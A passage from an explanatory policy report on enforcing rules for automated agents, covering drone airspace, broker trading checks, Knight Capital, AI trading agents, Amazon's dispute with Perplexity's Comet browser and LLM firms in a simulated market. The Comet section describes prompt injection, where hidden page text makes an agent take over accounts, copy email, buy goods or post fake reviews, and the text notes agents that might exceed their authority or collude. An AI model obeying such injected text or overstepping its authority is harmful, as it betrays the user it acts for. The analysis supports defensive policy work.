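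When many companies file at once, the one with the fastest connection can get the space. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, Jessen (2025) simulated a city where a sudden airspace restriction forced two providers to replan 40 flights. One provider's flight always lost at the original connection speeds, but its chances improved as Jessen slowed the other provider's connection to the index. A provider could therefore gain an advantage by moving its servers closer to the index, and an attacker could help one company by slowing another's connection.

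The rush also created a safety problem. Each plan the index accepted could make other providers' checks out of date and force those providers to check again. With 40 requests in 30 seconds, checking a plan could take almost 30 seconds. A drone already in the air had 60 seconds to get a new plan before it had to declare a contingency and perhaps cut its flight short. Jessen suggests giving priority to urgent replanning or coordinating the requests better.

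CNA tested other rules in live flights and simulations. Deciding conflicts by lottery instead of filing time reduced overall delays and conflicts, as did dividing flights into smaller boxes of airspace. CNA cautions that other scenarios still need testing. A lottery removes the reward for filing early, but a company could still improve its odds by entering flights it didn't intend to make.

CNA also tried four priority levels, with parcel delivery the lowest and emergencies such as wildfire monitoring the highest. Urgent flights got their slots more often. In crowded simulations, combining these levels with first come, first served cut the number of replanned flights by an average of 22% but raised cancellations by 15%. Operators declared their own priority in this scheme, so in real use someone would have to check that a flight declared as "search and rescue" really was one.

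A city could charge for reservations, as in the intersection auction, though the same objection about unequal budgets applies. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (2026), a proposed dissertation, argues that well-designed incentives can coordinate air traffic without centralised enforcement. That seems plausible for companies that want to stay in the network, but someone still has to collect the charges and exclude companies that don't pay.

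A simpler remedy for over-reservation would be to compare the space each company reserved with the space its drones used, and penalise large differences. F3548 already requires providers to keep logs to inform future fairness rules. ASTM began revising the standard in 2023 to address priority, negotiation and fairness.

### Aircraft outside the system

F3548 doesn't cover drones whose operators haven't joined. ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, but says this depends heavily on how many operators take part. If 80% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both drones are in the system in only 64% of encounters. Even if the system worked perfectly, preventing 99% of all drone collisions would require about 99.5% of drones to take part.

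Many outsiders fly legally within their pilots' sight. They are supposed to give way to drones on longer flights but often can't know that one is coming. Michael Healander, the chief executive of Airspace Link, says in Autonomy Global's *The Digital Roadway to the Sky* that close calls between the two groups are common. The problem he describes is real, though he has an interest in raising it because his company sells software that would help.

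Some drone operators ignore the rules altogether. CSIS cites more than 2,800 drones that entered restricted airspace near American football stadiums in the 2023 season. In January 2025, a drone hit a plane fighting wildfires in California and left a fist-sized hole, Flying reports. A provider can't keep a drone out by refusing its flight plan if the operator never submits one.

Helicopters and small planes also fly low. Many broadcast their position through a device called ADS-B Out, but some older and recreational aircraft don't carry one. Crewed aircraft have traditionally had right of way over drones. Part 108 would reverse this in some places by requiring crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports and heliports when landing or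 taking off, in busy controlled airspace (Classes B and C), and over the most densely populated areas.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to the trade site DroneXL. Drone manufacturers want more crewed aircraft to broadcast their position. Groups representing private pilots say that many old aircraft can't reasonably carry the equipment, and that drones should be responsible for avoiding collisions. The FAA favours electronic awareness in the long run, and its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls for moving away from a system that "accommodates the least equipped users".

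A more basic weakness is that the proposal wouldn't require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, such an aircraft would have to yield to a drone that its pilot may not see, and the drone might have no means of detecting the aircraft. An ADS-B receiver wouldn't help the pilot, because the proposal bars drones from transmitting ADS-B Out. Like fault in RSS, the rule would assign blame for a crash without ensuring that either aircraft could avoid it.

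CSIS objects that population density is a poor guide to this danger. Density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, but low-flying aircraft can be common over empty farmland. CSIS would require drones to detect other aircraft independently wherever they are likely to meet ones that don't broadcast. Some manufacturers say even the proposal's limited requirement is technically unrealistic.

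On-board detection is the last defence when a plan fails or the other aircraft never had one, but it leaves little time. A light aircraft at 50 m/s and a drone at 25 m/s flying towards each other would close a gap of 1.5 km in 20 seconds, during which the drone must spot the aircraft, predict its path and move out of the way. Allowing for every turn the pilot might make raises the same difficulty as worst-case planning for cars. Sensors on the ground could give earlier warning, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *NUAIR Receives FAA Letter of Acceptance for Surveillance-as-a-Service* reports that the FAA has accepted one such service. But the FAA's own radar doesn't cover most low-altitude airspace, so someone would have to build and pay for sensors along the drones' routes.

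## Trading programs on a stock exchange

American stock exchanges take orders only from their members, which are registered brokers or dealers. Rival firms' trading programs therefore have to send their orders through regulated companies, and the law requires those companies to check every order before it reaches the exchange.

### The broker's checks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the brokers' identification codes, without checking the orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that give customers direct access and to brokers that trade for themselves.

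Suppose a hedge fund, Firm A, runs a program that decides to buy 5,000 shares at $40 each. The order goes first to A's broker, whose software checks it against limits the broker set in advance. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires four kinds of financial check. It requires "appropriate" limits but lets the broker choose the figures, so the limits below are invented.

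| Check | Broker's limit for Firm A | An order the broker would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $10 million at stake in total | 5,000 shares at $40 when A already has $9.9 million at stake |
| Price | 5% above the market price | A bid of $60 for a $40 share |
| Size | 50,000 shares per order | 500,000 shares |
| Duplicates | Five identical orders in a second | The sixth |

The credit limit has to cover all of A's orders together. Otherwise A's program could send a hundred orders for $200,000 each, all small enough to pass the size check, and end up with $20 million of shares. The broker has a reason to set the limit carefully, since it generally has to settle trades its customer can't pay for. It also has a reason not to set the limit too low, because A could move to a broker that offers a higher one.

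The broker must also block trades in securities that the customer is not allowed to trade, keep unauthorised people off its trading systems and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so A can't loosen them or switch them off. The only exception is that the broker may hand over specific regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The first broker can't hand over the credit, price and size checks, and it remains responsible for every check, including those it hands over.

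The broker will therefore refuse an order that exceeds a limit even if A's program is faulty, pursues only A's interests or doesn't encode the rule. A doesn't have to disclose its strategy, because the order includes the price and quantity that the broker checks. The system does depend on the broker complying. Many trading firms are brokers themselves, and in those firms the company that profits from the trading also runs the checks.

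### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of these firms, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2011 and 2012, for itself and its customers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market, went wrong on 1 August 2012.

The router's servers still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code that reused the old code's activation signal, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

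On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the signal activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares that it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost over $460 million closing these positions.

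Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Several simple checks would have limited the damage. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, and it had no procedure for shutting the router down. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router in roughly a second.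 Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had a price check, which limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even where it applied, it would have let through any number of orders near the current price.

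In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise and some got better ones.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The fault had already cost the firm $460 million, and a company that ignores a risk of that size probably won't be deterred by a further $12 million. The case is a better argument for inspecting brokers' controls before anything goes wrong. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

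### The flash crash of May 2010

A functioning capital limit would have contained the fault at Knight, because one firm was sending all the bad orders. It would have helped much less on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint account that September.

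Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next.

High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume without adding much real demand. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which pushed prices down further.

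The fall spread from futures to shares. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point, and as buyers withdrew, a few shares traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

All of this happened without an order that a broker's software would have recognised as a mistake. The fund intended its sale and made it in pieces of ordinary size at market prices, and the high-speed programs held small positions. The damage came from how the programs reacted to each other, which no single broker could see. Futures prices stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned when trading resumed.

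### Price bands, halts and kill switches

The exchanges now apply limits to the market as well as to each order. The first is a price band for each share, known as limit up-limit down. The band is centered on the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges can't carry out trades at prices outside the band. During the regular trading day the bands are as follows.

| Share | Furthest a trade can be from the average price |
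|---|---|
| Large companies and some exchange-traded funds, above $3 | 5% |
| Other listed shares above $3 | 10% |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Shares below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for large companies and for shares at $3 or less. Before then, if Firm A's $40 share belongs to a large company, its band runs from $38 to $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. The share can still fall by far more than 5% in a day, since the band moves with the average.

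A second set of limits halts the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for 15 minutes again if the fall reaches 13% before then. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

Exchanges also offer kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's open orders and block new ones. There is no standard threshold, and on Nasdaq, for example, members can choose the level of exposure at which the switch operates. An exchange's kill switch is useful because it runs outside the firm whose software may be failing, though a firm as disorganised as Knight might not have set one. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have their own kill function as well. National regulators have supervised these firms differently, and in February 2026 the EU's markets regulator issued a briefing to make supervision of pre-trade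 controls, testing and outsourcing more consistent (ESMA, 2026).

### Whether halts calm a market

Trading halts are meant to give people time to check whether a fall has a real cause, and to give buyers time to arrive. But nobody can sell during a halt, so traders may hurry to sell as the market nears the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows that it can arise in a model where every trader behaves rationally.

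Trading halts worked badly in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market fell 5%, reopened after the halt, and was down 7% within minutes. On 7 January the trading day lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

American halts worked better in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The market reached the 7% threshold on four days and never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had helped to calm trading. That is hard to confirm, because nobody can observe the same days without halts, and on three of the four days the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. But prices didn't fall quickly to the next threshold as they had in China. One likely reason is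 that the first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, while the Chinese ones were only two points apart, so a trader in Shanghai had much more reason to fear that the market would close before they could sell.

Pausing trading in individual shares can create new problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders had difficulty pricing funds while some of those shares weren't trading.

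### Why these rules can be enforced

Enforcement works much better on a stock exchange than on roads or in the air, mainly because a trade exists only if the exchange records it. An order that the broker refuses therefore has no effect, whereas a car can enter Dresner and Stone's intersection even after the manager refuses its request. The exchange also knows which member sent each order, and checking a price and a quantity against a limit takes a computer far less time than it takes to judge whether a car was driving reasonably. When the checks fail, the regulator can hold a licensed company liable without finding the person who wrote the program.

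However, each broker sees only the trading that a firm does through it. If Firm A has accounts with three brokers that each let it risk $10 million, it can risk $30 million without exceeding any broker's limit.

Manipulation is a harder problem, because it can consist entirely of permitted orders. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at a little above the market price of $40. The trader places orders to buy 20,000 shares at $39.98, and other programs treat this as a sign of demand and raise their bids to $40.05. The trader sells to them and cancels the buy orders. This is spoofing, which is illegal because the trader never meant to buy. Yet every order could pass the broker's checks, and cancelling an order is normal. Collusion between programs can pass the checks in the same way.

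Regulators therefore have to rely on deterrence. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) how firms watch related accounts for wash trades, which can earn rebates from exchanges, and for trades arranged in advance to make a share look active. Enforcement can be slow. American authorities took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing on the day of the flash crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

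Software can help find suspicious patterns, but the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, doesn't think it can establish intent. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) said that an algorithm's finding can't be the sole basis for enforcement. Intent will be even harder to establish if a program learns to spoof by trial and error and its owner never asked it to.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

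Regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. SEC Chairman Atkins said in March 2026 that the agency's duty to protect investors is "technology neutral". In May, he added in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy and that the SEC won't tell them which models to use. He also warned that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools. That month, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published a non-binding set of supervisory tools that covers AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

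FINRA's advice on AI agents has become more specific. In December 2025 it warned that agents might exceed their authority, that their reasoning could be difficult to audit, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight. A year later it suggested, among other measures, that firms keep detailed logs, establish clear authority to shut agents down, and deny agents access to trading or payment systems (Almazora 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). By then a quarter of its member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

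Those suggestions concern brokers' agents, but customers now have agents too. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood announced that customers could let AI agents trade shares from a separate account (Bloomberg Law, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). The agent can spend only the money in that account, which protects the customer's other savings however the agent behaves.

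Seven members of Congress wrote to Atkins about such services in June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They pointed out that brokers state in their disclaimers that they don't supervise or audit the agents, and asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's duties. The answer should be no for the Market Access Rule, since its checks apply to an order regardless of what produced it. It is less clear who is responsible for a bad investment decision, because Atkins' principle covers tools that firms deploy, and here the customer deploys the agent.

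The letter also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way. If 100,000 customers' agents read the same false rumour and each sold $5,000 of one company's shares, they would sell $500 million between them. A broker checking each customer's orders would see nothing unusual, and the exchange's price band would take effect only after the price had begun to fall.

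## Shopping agents on websites: terms of use, courts and public guidance

American law requires a broker to check every share order, whatever program sends it, but no law requires similar checks on AI agents that shop online. Website owners mostly write their own rules for visiting agents, and some, such as Amazon, also sell competing agents. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users, tests whether a website owner can get a court to enforce such rules.

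### How Comet shops on Amazon

Suppose a customer asks Comet, Perplexity's browser, to buy a toaster for at most $40. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where a model picks the next step, such as opening a product page. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, and the process repeats until it has bought the toaster. All the requests that reach Amazon come from the customer's logged-in browser, so they look much like those of somebody shopping by hand.

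Amazon can refuse any order, because no order exists until its servers accept it. But to refuse agents and still serve people, it has to tell them apart. Each request includes a user-agent string, a short label that names the browser, and Perplexity's Comet browser sent the label of Google's Chrome. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's agents weren't authorised to use the store, according to a law firm's account of the case, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept Comet out, according to a second law firm's account, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

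Browsers often borrow each other's labels. As Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, some websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so Chrome's label also mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the small browsers Vivaldi and Brave mostly use Chrome's. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that Perplexity meant to deceive anyone. Perplexity's refusal to change the label after Amazon objected is harder to explain by compatibility.

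### What the two companies argue

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025)). The complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes at length, objects mainly that Comet poses as a human shopper, exposes customers to criminals, and spoils the personalised shopping experience that Amazon has spent decades developing.

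The security objection is mainly about prompt injection. AI models don't reliably separate their user's instructions from other text they process, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and the model may follow them. In a demonstration by Brave's researchers, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page, and instructions hidden on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and copy email from their Gmail.

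On Amazon, the instructions could come from another site the customer has open or from Amazon's own pages, such as a seller's product photo. An attacker could then make the agent buy things or write fake reviews. Educated Guesswork accepts that this would be bad but doubts that it explains the lawsuit, because ordinary card fraud is easier and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over their other security flaws. Identification would also solve only part of the problem. It would let Amazon block orders from Comet after somebody found a flaw, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following instructions hidden in a photo.

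Perplexity replies that an agent inherits its user's permission (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). In its view, customers may shop on Amazon with the software they choose. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Dorothy Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

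### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. It is a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 can also sue under it.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued, though she thought the question was close. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent a website has prohibited may break the law even if the customer has given it permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay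 on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. In Wilson Sonsini's account, the judges found that the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers don't. They also decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was using the Assistant to get in, although with Perplexity's help. The Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the CFAA applies to persons and the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Courts also read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make its customers criminals. The California claim failed for the same reasons.

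The main question is who does the shopping when the customer gives the order and the company's model picks every click. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if somebody cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer couldn't be the only one accessing the store. Comet does need that connection today, but Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside the browser, and the agent would then work without it. Amazon would presumably dislike that just as much. Conversely, a company could send commands through a customer's browser that had nothing to do with what the customer asked for, and the requests would still come from the customer's computer.

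The location of the computers is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge. Relying on it also gives developers an incentive to make their agents harder for websites to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. This is sensible legal advice, but websites can recognise traffic from a company's servers much more easily than traffic from a customer's home.

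The judges kept the ruling narrow, saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they also preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through terms of service "for its users". The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

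On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If that statement was about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation challenges the fact on which the August ruling rests.

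### Suing over the terms of use

Constantin writes that the amended complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, is an encouraging precedent for Amazon. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ hadn't accessed the profiles "without authorization" under the CFAA. But LinkedIn then argued in the district court that hiQ had broken its user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent ban on hiQ's scraping and $500,000 in damages.

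But hiQ itself had broken the agreement, partly by using fake profiles. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", so the party in breach may be the customer. Amazon could close that customer's account or even sue, but it would be punishing the people it wants to sell to. Goldman warns more broadly that if such terms carry legal force, people could incur serious liability by visiting a website without first checking whether its owner allows their software.

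Customers consent to Amazon's terms by using the store, but the contract gives Amazon no way to tell when a customer has broken them. For that, Amazon still needs agents to disclose what they are, or a way to recognise those that don't.

### Recognising and refusing an agent

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website names programs and the pages they should stay away from. According to Digiday, an analyst noticed in August 2025 that Amazon's file now excluded bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, after earlier additions aimed at Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's shopping-capable agent, Project Mariner. By November it also excluded the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live pages for its users (Modern Retail (2025)).

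A robots.txt file can't block a program. It works only if the program reads it, finds its own name and leaves; otherwise the server still sends the page. The internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file also doesn't apply to an agent that identifies itself as Chrome.

Websites can also look for signs of automation, such as inhumanly fast clicking or a connection from a data centre, and set puzzles or limit the number of requests. These methods can block an agent without its cooperation, but they rely on guesswork. Some scrapers send their traffic through home internet connections to avoid detection, and Comet's traffic already comes from a home connection. If Amazon makes its tests stricter, it will catch more agents but also turn away more people, perhaps including blind customers whose screen readers make their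 browsing look unusual.

Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force began developing in 2025, lets a website verify whose agent sent a request by checking a signature instead of guessing. Firm A creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a valid one shows that the request came from Firm A's agent and not from a program using its name. The signature also covers the website's address and an expiry time, so a copy is of little use on other websites or after it expires.

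An agent can hide by leaving the signature out. Its requests then look like those from an ordinary browser, and Amazon can't block all unsigned requests without blocking nearly all its customers. The scheme also suits agents that run on a company's own servers better than agents like Comet, which run on customers' computers. If every customer's computer held the same secret key, somebody would soon copy it, so Perplexity would have to sign the requests on its servers or give each copy of the browser its own key.

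Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the customer also provides a signature. If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the customer checks the basket and signs it too. If the customer will be away, they sign instructions in advance, for instance to buy a toaster for at most $40 by Friday. The shop and the payment company can then refuse an order outside those terms, whatever led the agent to place it. The signature shows that somebody with the customer's key approved the terms, and it gives everyone a record to use in a dispute if the wrong item arrives.

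A verified identity doesn't show that an action is safe, and an approved payment shows only that the price and the other signed terms were acceptable. Here is what each would do for Firm A's agent if a customer had signed an approval to buy a toaster for no more than $40.

| What goes wrong | Would the agent's signature stop it? | Would the customer's signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another program claims to be Firm A's agent | Yes | Only when it tries to pay |
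| Hidden text makes the agent order a $900 camera | No | Yes |
| Hidden text makes it choose a shoddy toaster for $39 | No | No |
| Hidden text makes it post a fake review | No | No |

The last two need a check on the action itself. For the shoddy toaster, that check would have to judge whether the purchase serves the customer.

### Amazon as rule-maker and competitor

Courts are slower than a host's own blocks. Amazon's first injunction took four months to win and never took effect. When Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the agent. Meta declined, and Amazon started blocking Muse on a Sunday evening. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes objections about security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself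 and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

There is a good case for letting Amazon decide which shopping agents may use its store. It sees all the traffic there, deals with customers when an order goes wrong, and can act before a regulator knows of a problem. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, and says they should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Few people would want to force a restaurant to accept orders from an app that it believes mishandles its customers' passwords.

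But Amazon also loses money to safe agents, because they can ignore the "sponsored" products that merchants pay Amazon to place high in the search results. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Scot Wingo, whose company helps shops sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be the "front door" and not "the back end of the internet".

Suppose outside agents place 1,000 orders a day on a shopping site. Each day they cause $100 of fraud and cost the site $500 in lost advertising revenue, but save customers $1,000 worth of time. The fraud alone would hardly justify a ban. But a ban would earn the site $600 a day if the customers then ordered by hand, because the site doesn't bear the loss of their time. The site could truthfully cite security as a reason for the ban, even though preventing fraud accounts for only a sixth of its gain. Outsiders rarely know the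 real figures.

The conflict of interest also discourages agents from identifying themselves. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves and to accept its decision if it doesn't want them. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so a company that expects exclusion does better to hide its agent, which means that disclosure isn't incentive compatible. Agents would probably identify themselves honestly more often if Amazon published its conditions for admission, such as protection against prompt injection, and admitted every agent that met them.

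Somebody other than Amazon would have to check that the company applied the same conditions to Rufus. Stock exchanges are a possible model. They write rules for their members but must file changes with the SEC, which can reject them. Online shops have no equivalent oversight of their rules. The Ninth Circuit judges considered competition when they weighed the injunction, which they thought "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", but a court can do this only in cases brought before it.

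Educated Guesswork rejects even a fair version of such rules. It argues that a browser is the user's agent, and that people may block advertisements, enlarge the text or have a machine read the page aloud without asking the website. If Amazon can ban Comet through its terms, another site can ban ad blockers too. The argument is strong for changes to how a page looks on the user's own screen, but weaker for an agent that places orders and writes reviews, because those affect sellers and other customers, who never chose to use Comet.

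### What public bodies propose

The big platforms could also agree on rules among themselves, but Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, treats that as an open question. Public bodies have begun to look at the problem but have not yet set any rules.

Australia's industry department paid the Gradient Institute to write *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents can rely on. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, but no organisation can control the others' agents on its own. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority, so any governance comes from many separate bodies.

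For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, or describe the gap if nobody can. The further an organisation moves from the first tier, the more it depends on shared agreements and public infrastructure that it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues don't recommend policies or say who should make the rules, and the report doesn't commit the government to anything.

Amazon's store doesn't fit neatly into these tiers. A merchant who has accepted Amazon's terms is roughly in the second tier. Perplexity accepted no such agreement, which suggests the third, but the store has a central authority, and the dispute is about how far its power extends. Reid and colleagues also exclude failures in which a human principal doesn't follow the agreed governance. That keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves out one of the main reasons an enforcer is needed, which is that a firm may profit by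 sending its agent to break the rules.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris in 2026 that led to a memo on agents from different developers and operators. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* lists five areas for action:

- standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to somebody responsible
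- tests of how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude
- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents
- reporting of incidents before they spread
- liability, insurance and procurement rules that reward good behaviour

The memo is not binding, and it divides the work among developers, deployers, evaluators, policymakers and regulators. Its combination of measures seems right, because without liability, an ID only helps a victim identify whom to complain about. Containment raises the same question as the Amazon case, because anyone who can automatically cut off an agent can also cut off a competitor. Somebody therefore has to decide who holds that power and who reviews its use.

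In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It expects industry to lead the writing of the standards, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do, building on existing login and authorisation standards. Its examples were agents that companies use for their own office work, security and software development. A company can give each of its own agents an identity and refuse any agent without one, but Amazon can't do that with agents that arrive through its customers' browsers. A standard for employers' own agents also wouldn't require Perplexity to label Comet.

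## AI firms in a simulated market with a public regulator

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a regulator in a simulated market where language models ran rival firms. The regulator, itself a program, fined firms whose output looked like collusion. Unlike Amazon, it sells nothing, and it publishes its rules in advance.

### Dividing a market without communicating

The market follows Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. The experiment's version comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Each of the two firms can make up to 100 units a round across two products. Each product's price in dollars is 100 minus half the two firms' combined output of that product.

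In this example, the products are called flour and sugar. Firm A makes flour for $40 a unit and sugar for $50, while Firm B has the opposite costs. When A makes 47 units of flour and B makes 27, neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Flour then sells for about $63 a unit. Sugar sells for the same price with the firms' quantities swapped, and each firm earns $1,444 a round across both products.

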